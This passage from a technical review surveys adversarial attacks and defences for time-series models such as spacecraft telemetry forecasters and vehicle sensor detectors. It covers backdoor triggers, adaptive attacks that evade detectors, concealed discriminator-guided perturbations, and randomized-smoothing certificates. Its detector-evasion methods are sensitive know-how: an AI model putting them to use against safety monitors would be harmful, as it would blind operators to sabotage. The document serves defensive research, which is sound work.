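where X is the recent telemetry. Without the trigger, they behaved almost exactly like the clean model. An attacker could use this to make the model keep predicting a fault, which might repeatedly send the spacecraft into safe mode.

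*Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the competition, in which 217 teams had to reconstruct the triggers in 45 models. Each trigger was 75 readings long in three channels, or about half a day of telemetry. The winner searched for a rough version of each trigger, added it to clean telemetry, and used the resulting change in the forecast as the next guess. If the guess is the true trigger, the procedure returns it unchanged, so repeating the procedure can bring a good first guess closer to the answer.

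The winner's average error was 4.4% of the trigger's range, compared with 15.0% for the organisers' own method and 17.3% for submitting all zeros. This is good evidence that an inspector can recover a trigger, but it helped the teams a lot to know the trigger's length and that the models would repeat it. The competition also didn't measure how often the methods would falsely report a trigger in a clean model.

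Inspectors would often face that problem in practice, because a model can learn a similar response from a new sequence of commands or a gradual change in the spacecraft, without any attack. Kotowski and colleagues therefore want methods that reconstruct the pattern, so that a spacecraft engineer can judge whether it is a manoeuvre or sabotage.

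## Attackers who know the detector, and what can be proved against them

An attacker who has a copy of the detector can treat it as part of the target. BIM looks for a change that raises the classifier's loss J. To evade a detector as well, the attacker tries to raise

J(x′, y) − λ · s(x′),

where s(x′) is the detector's suspicion score for the altered series and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to staying hidden. The loop of small steps and clipping stays the same. Many of the detection rates reported so far come from gray-box tests, so they show only how well a detector recognises attackers who make no effort to hide from it.

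### How the image detectors failed

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detection methods from seven papers and broke all ten by choosing a suitable loss function for each. The detectors relied on properties thought to be intrinsic to adversarial images. Carlini and Wagner conclude that these properties are not intrinsic, so an attacker who knows about them can remove them.

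A stronger attack defeated feature squeezing in 2018, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). The review also lists Carlini and Wagner's advice for later work, which includes testing on several datasets, using a strong attack, and reporting both detection and false alarm rates.

By 2020 most researchers tested their defences against an adaptive attacker, but the attackers were too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which came with an adaptive test, and circumvented every one. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen, but a common mistake in the original tests was to reuse an attack designed for an earlier defence without changing it to fit the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original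 papers, and usually used plain gradient descent on a better loss function.

One of the thirteen was Yang and colleagues' temporal-dependency test for speech, which compares a transcript of the first half of a recording with the beginning of the full transcript. An attacker who knows about the test can add a term to the loss requiring the first half of the recording, transcribed on its own, to produce the first half of the chosen phrase. The area under the ROC curve of 0.936 therefore applies only to attackers who don't know about the test.

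Some of the techniques that Tramèr and colleagues describe can also be used against sensor detectors. Several of these detectors contain a step without a useful gradient, such as rounding or sample entropy, which relies on a count of matches that usually stays the same when a reading moves slightly. The attacker can run the real step to get the detector's score and use a smooth approximation of that step to get the gradient. For rounding, the approximation can be the unrounded input.

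If the detector reads a network's internal values, the attacker can pick a genuine series from another class and alter x until it produces matching internal values. Data from a faulty engine would then give internal values and a final answer like those for one particular healthy engine.

The situation has not improved much since. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews a decade of defences for image models and finds none that is scalable, has provable guarantees and is robust in practice across the relevant attacks.

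### A discriminator inside the attack

Sokerin and colleagues applied the same idea to time series. They first trained a discriminator D, a network that estimates the probability that an attacker has altered a series. Training began with strong perturbations. Whenever the discriminator's accuracy exceeded 90%, they made the perturbations 20% weaker and trained it again, which took three to eight rounds. They then froze the discriminator and put it into the attack:

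x ← x + ε · sign(∇[J(f(x), y) − α · log D(x)]).

The second term grows as D(x) falls towards zero, so each step changes the input both to fool the classifier and to make the discriminator classify it as clean. A variant combines the two goals with a harmonic mean, so the attacker doesn't have to choose the weight α.

The six-dataset test used convolutional, recurrent, transformer and state-space networks as classifiers. It measured each attack's efficiency, which is 1 minus the classifier's F1 score on the attacked series, and its concealability, which is 1 minus the discriminator's F1 score. A higher score on either means a more successful attack.

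| Attack | Efficiency | Concealability |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM | 0.861 | 0.239 |
| Pialla and colleagues' smooth attack | 0.618 | 0.641 |
| Iterative FGSM with discriminator, weighted sum | 0.744 | 0.878 |
| Iterative FGSM with discriminator, harmonic mean | 0.819 | 0.800 |

The weighted sum raised concealability from 0.239 to 0.878 and lowered efficiency from 0.861 to 0.744. If the discriminator raised no false alarms, these averages would mean it caught about 61% of the ordinary attacks but only about 6.5% of the concealed ones. Efficiency slightly overstates the attacker's success because it also counts errors the classifier makes without an attack. Most of the classifiers had an F1 score above 0.9 on clean data, so their efficiency would be up to 0.1 before any attack.

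Sokerin and colleagues used the same discriminator to guide the attack and to measure its concealment, and they describe no second detector that the attacker hadn't used. Their result therefore shows that a discriminator of this kind offers little protection once an attacker has a copy of it. The altered series may not be hard to detect in general, since a discriminator with a different architecture, or the same one retrained on concealed series, might still catch them.

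The researchers also chose the best attack settings and the best iteration using a score that combines the two reported measures. An attacker with copies of both networks could do this, but one who had to guess at the detector could not. The comparison with the smooth attack is uneven because that attack doesn't use the discriminator's gradient.

The method worked poorly with SimBA, a query-based attack. SimBA picks one reading at random, moves it up or down by a fixed amount, and keeps the change if the classifier becomes less confident in the true label. Sokerin and colleagues suggest that such random changes leave no pattern for a discriminator to learn, so the penalty gives the attacker little guidance. For the same reason, a defender would have trouble training a discriminator to detect SimBA. But the researchers generally evaluated SimBA only after at least 1,300 iterations, which is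 too slow for an attack on a live stream.

### Attacking an anomaly detector directly

When the model under attack is itself an anomaly detector, the attacker needs to fool only one model. In their 2022 study of spacecraft telemetry and other data, Tariq and colleagues attacked several such detectors. One of them, MSCRED, is a network that learns to reconstruct normal readings, and it had an F1 score of 0.890 on simulated data. FGSM and PGD each lowered that score to 0.49 with perturbations of at most a tenth of a standard deviation. When the attacker computed the perturbations on a simpler surrogate model, the scores were 0.67 and 0.66.

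On server readings, PGD lowered the F1 score of a graph-based detector from 0.999 to 0.665, or to 0.749 when the attack used a surrogate model. Tariq and colleagues also mention that FGSM and PGD worked just as well on an intrusion detector for a vehicle's CAN bus, but their paper gives no figures.

The researchers describe MSCRED as flagging everything, but its precision of 0.487 and recall of 0.500 look more like the scores of a detector that flagged nothing, averaged over normal and anomalous steps. The detector would be useless either way, but an operator would notice constant alarms much sooner than silence.

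Newer detectors are also vulnerable. *Fortifying Time Series* tested the anomaly detector COUTA against an attacker with a DTW budget of 1.0. COUTA's F1 score fell from 0.575 to 0.253 on server data and from 0.682 to 0.084 on UCR-1, a single-channel benchmark series.

### Voting over noisy copies

A certificate avoids the contest between attackers and testers, because it covers every perturbation within a budget, including ones that nobody has thought of. The most common way to get one is randomized smoothing. The operator adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy and takes the most common label. Suppose the classifier gives label A to a share p_A of the noisy copies and the runner-up to a share p_B. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that the most common label can't change as long as the Euclidean norm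 of the perturbation is below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. For example, 90% of a normal distribution lies below 1.28 standard deviations above its mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28. With σ = 0.4, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1,

R = 0.2 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.51.

If the boundary between two classes is straight and 90% of the noisy copies fall on one side, the original point must lie 1.28 noise standard deviations from the boundary, which is 1.28 × 0.4 = 0.51. The proof shows that no other boundary shape with the same vote shares lets a smaller perturbation change the result.

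This certified radius is small for a long series. A perturbation with a Euclidean norm of 0.51, spread evenly over 500 readings, changes each by 0.51/√500 ≈ 0.023. The usual attack with ε = 0.1 can reach a norm of 2.24 over the same 500 readings, more than four times the certified radius.

Taking more noisy copies increases the radius only slowly. Even if all 1,000 copies get the same label, an operator can be 99.9% sure only that p_A is at least 0.993, which limits the radius to 0.98 at σ = 0.4. With 100,000 copies, the limit is about 1.5. The same radius allows a larger change per reading when the window is shorter. A radius of 0.51 allows a change of 0.11 per reading over 20 readings from one channel, and 0.07 per reading over 20 readings from three channels.

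The guarantee also applies only to the vote, not to the original classifier. It ensures that the label will stay the same, not that it is correct, so a classifier that gave every series the same label would have an unlimited radius.

More noise increases the radius but makes classification harder. *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured this trade-off on six UCR datasets, using a related formula for the radius. On ChlorineConcentration, raising the noise level σ from 0.1 to 0.4 increased a convolutional network's average radius from 0.14 to 0.24 but lowered its accuracy from 82% to 60%.

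Their own method is meant to make the vote more decisive. They train one network on noisy series with about a tenth of the readings set to zero. To classify a series, they apply five fixed masks to each noisy copy, each hiding different readings, average the network's five outputs for that copy, and take the vote. This imitates an ensemble of five networks but takes about a fifth of the time to train.

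At σ = 0.4, the masks raised the average radius on ChlorineConcentration from 0.24 to 0.53, with an accuracy of 58.5%. A PGD attack with a Euclidean budget of 0.5 succeeded on 99% of series against an ordinary network, 79% against plain smoothing and 47% against the masked version. On SyntheticControl at σ = 0.8, however, the masks reduced the average radius from 1.25 to 1.07 and the accuracy from 100% to 83%. With 1,000 noisy copies and five masks, each window requires 5,000 runs of the network, or 50,000 a second on a stream with ten windows a second.

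### A certificate measured by DTW

*Fortifying Time Series* adapts smoothing to anomaly detectors and to budgets measured by DTW. An anomaly detector's scores have no upper limit, so a few extreme values could dominate an average. The method therefore takes the median score over 1,000 noisy copies, after removing some of the noise.

Gaussian noise limits how far an attacker can move this median. If the perturbation has a Euclidean norm of at most r, the new median can't be higher than the percentile

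Φ(r/σ)

of the original scores, or lower than the percentile Φ(−r/σ). With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.5, these are the 84th and 16th percentiles. If the 84th percentile is below the threshold, no perturbation of that size can cause a false alarm. If the 16th percentile is above the threshold, no perturbation of that size can hide the anomaly.

The next step converts r into a DTW budget. The method draws a band around the original window, running from the lowest to the highest reading within four steps on either side of each point. A series that stays inside the band might be a stretched or shifted version of the original, with a DTW distance of zero. Only the parts outside the band are sure to add to the distance.

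Let Δ_i be the distance from reading i to the farther edge of the band, M the largest of these distances and R = √(Σ Δ_i²) the largest Euclidean change that could remain inside the band. (This R is not the smoothing radius in the previous formula.) The published DTW radius is

e = √(M² + r² − R²) − M if r > R, and 0 otherwise.

This formula appears to overstate the radius. The derivation computes the smallest excursion outside the band that takes the series beyond Euclidean distance r, assuming that the attacker puts the whole excursion into one reading. An attacker who spreads it over all readings in proportion to Δ_i needs an excursion of only r − R. For a window of 50 readings with Δ_i = 0.05 each, R is 0.35. With r = 0.5, the published formula gives a radius of 0.31, but the derivation justifies only 0.15. The share of windows with a radius above zero is unaffected, because both formulas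 give a positive radius whenever r exceeds R.

The DTW certificate also adds no protection beyond the Euclidean guarantee. Its proof shows that every series within DTW distance e is also within Euclidean distance r, so the Euclidean guarantee already covers it. Expressing the budget in DTW units only helps an operator identify which distortions in time are safe.

Steep signals are especially hard to certify because their bands are wide. Suppose a car brakes evenly from 27 metres per second to a standstill over 50 readings. Each reading can be 2.2 metres per second from the edge of the band, which makes R about 2 after dividing by the window's standard deviation. With 1,000 noisy copies and σ = 0.5, r can't exceed 1.23, even if every noisy score falls on the same side of the threshold. Since r is smaller than R, the window would get no certificate, though a window of steady driving might.

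The tests covered three detectors on eight datasets. The table shows some of the results for σ = 0.5.

| Detector | Data | F1 without smoothing | F1 with smoothing | Windows with a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COUTA | SMAP satellite | 0.794 | 0.961 | 51% |
| COUTA | Mars rover | 0.911 | 0.706 | 56% |
| DeepSVDDTS | Servers | 0.725 | 0.733 | 94% |
| TimesNet | Water | 0.778 | 0.550 | 99% |
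| COUTA | Credit cards | 0.192 | 0.003 | 99.9% |
| COUTA | UCR-1 | 0.672 | 0.949 | 69% |

Smoothing improved detection in some cases and severely worsened it in others. On the credit card data, almost every window had a certificate, but the detector no longer worked. All these F1 scores are inflated, because they count a whole anomalous stretch as detected if the detector flags any step in it.

Average radii were between 0.01 and 0.35. For COUTA on UCR-1, the average was 0.18, which allows about 0.025 per reading when spread over a 50-step window, even before correcting the formula. Raising σ increases the radius but lowers detection performance. On the server data, going from σ = 1 to σ = 2 raised COUTA's average radius from 0.12 to 0.46 and lowered its F1 score from 0.67 to 0.32. Longer windows are also harder to certify. With 200 steps instead of 50, the share of windows with a certificate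 fell from 78% to 41%.

In a direct attack with a DTW budget of 1.0, the smoothed COUTA detector did much better than the undefended one. On UCR-1, its F1 score was 0.948, compared with 0.084 without a defence and 0.761 with an earlier form of smoothing certified for Euclidean budgets. But the budget was well above the average certified radii, so the certificates don't guarantee these scores. The DTW certificate also can't explain the advantage over the earlier smoothing, because computing it doesn't change which windows the detector flags. The median and the noise removal are more likely reasons. If the attacker in this test ignored the smoothing when computing the perturbation, one who accounted for it might do considerably better.

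The certificate guarantees that a small perturbation won't change the detector's verdict. That is useful when an attacker tries to mask an engine fault, but when a sensor is spoofed, the perturbation is what the detector should find, and the guarantee means that the detector will miss it. Suppose a detector scales speeds by a standard deviation of 8 metres per second. A constant false offset of 0.05 metres per second then has a Euclidean norm of 0.044 over 50 readings. If the clean window's certified radius is larger than that, the detector provably raises no alarm while the estimated position drifts by three metres a minute.

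### Refusing inputs that an attacker could have produced

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, offer a guarantee about detection itself. Their detector should refuse every input that an attacker has pushed into another class with a change of Euclidean norm at most ε, though it may also refuse some clean inputs. They designed and tested it for images, but the argument applies to any classifier that gives each class a score.

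The margin q is the gap between the highest class score and the second highest. Suppose the clean input x favours "faulty" by q(x), and the altered input x̂ favours "healthy" by q(x̂). The attacker must have shifted the difference between the two scores by q(x) + q(x̂). If the network's outputs can't change by more than L times the size of the perturbation, then

q(x) + q(x̂) ≤ √2 · L · ε.

L is called the Lipschitz constant. Since q(x) can't be negative, every successful attack leaves a margin of at most √2 · L · ε. The detector can therefore refuse all inputs with a margin below that limit, however the attacker computed the perturbation. With L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.14.

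This guarantee requires a reliable value for L. The researchers used SortNet, a network with a built-in limit of L = 1, on small colour photographs. The detector caught every successful attack, but it also refused many clean images:

| Budget ε | Clean images refused |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5% |
| 0.3 | 31.5% |
| 0.5 | 58.5% |
| 1.0 | 95.0% |

Spreading the smallest of these budgets, a norm of 0.1, evenly over the 3,072 values in such an image changes each value by less than half of one brightness level out of 255.

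Zhang, Zhu and colleagues compare this with a simpler rule that refuses an input if its certified radius is smaller than ε. At ε = 0.1, the simpler rule refused 22.0% of clean images. By their formulas, the two rules are the same, because the certified radius is the margin divided by √2 · L. The lower false alarm rate must therefore come from a difference in how they calculated the radius, not from the new theorem.

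Ordinary networks have no useful known value of L, so the researchers estimate one near each input z. They run BIM on z within the budget ε to get z′, then measure how much the margin fell. When they substitute this estimate into a version of the inequality above and simplify, their simpler detector reduces to checking whether BIM can change the label of z within the budget.

This test makes sense because if an attacker moved a clean input by at most ε to reach z, the clean input is within ε of z and has a different label. A perfect search starting from z would always find such a point, but BIM can miss it. The guarantee for ordinary networks is therefore conditional, and checking the condition requires the clean input, which researchers have in an experiment but a car that has received only z does not.

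The reduction also explains the false alarms, because the detector rejects a clean input whenever BIM could have attacked it successfully. On the small photographs, the simpler detector rejected 29.5% of clean images at ε = 0.1 and 92.7% at ε = 0.5. Training the classifier on attacked examples lowered the rate at ε = 0.5 to 29.8%, though such training usually reduces accuracy on clean data somewhat.

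Time-series classifiers would probably have the same problem. In the UCR tests by Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, BIM lowered accuracy by about 57 percentage points on average. A detector that refused every series whose label BIM can change would have refused at least 57% of the clean series on average, and at least 70% of the clean engine recordings in FordA.

The researchers did test an adaptive attacker, who looked for the misclassified input with the largest possible margin. On the small photographs, the simpler detector still caught every successful attack. But at ε = 0.1, only 9% of successful adaptive attacks met the condition for the guarantee, compared with 76% of successful BIM attacks. Searching harder for the estimate of L raised the 9% to 98% but also increased the false alarm rate by about two percentage points.

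On larger photographs, the simpler detector missed 12.6% of the adaptive attacks that fooled the classifier at ε = 0.1, and a more elaborate version missed 1%. These attacks increased the margin at z, but the simpler detector's result depends on whether BIM succeeds from z. An attacker who targeted the whole defence, as Tramèr and colleagues advise, would look for altered inputs from which BIM fails, and might evade the simpler detector more often.

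A system that refuses an input also needs a fallback. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest a safe stop for self-driving cars. At ten windows a second, the lowest false alarm rate in the SortNet table would produce about one refusal a second, so a car could not stop at every refusal.
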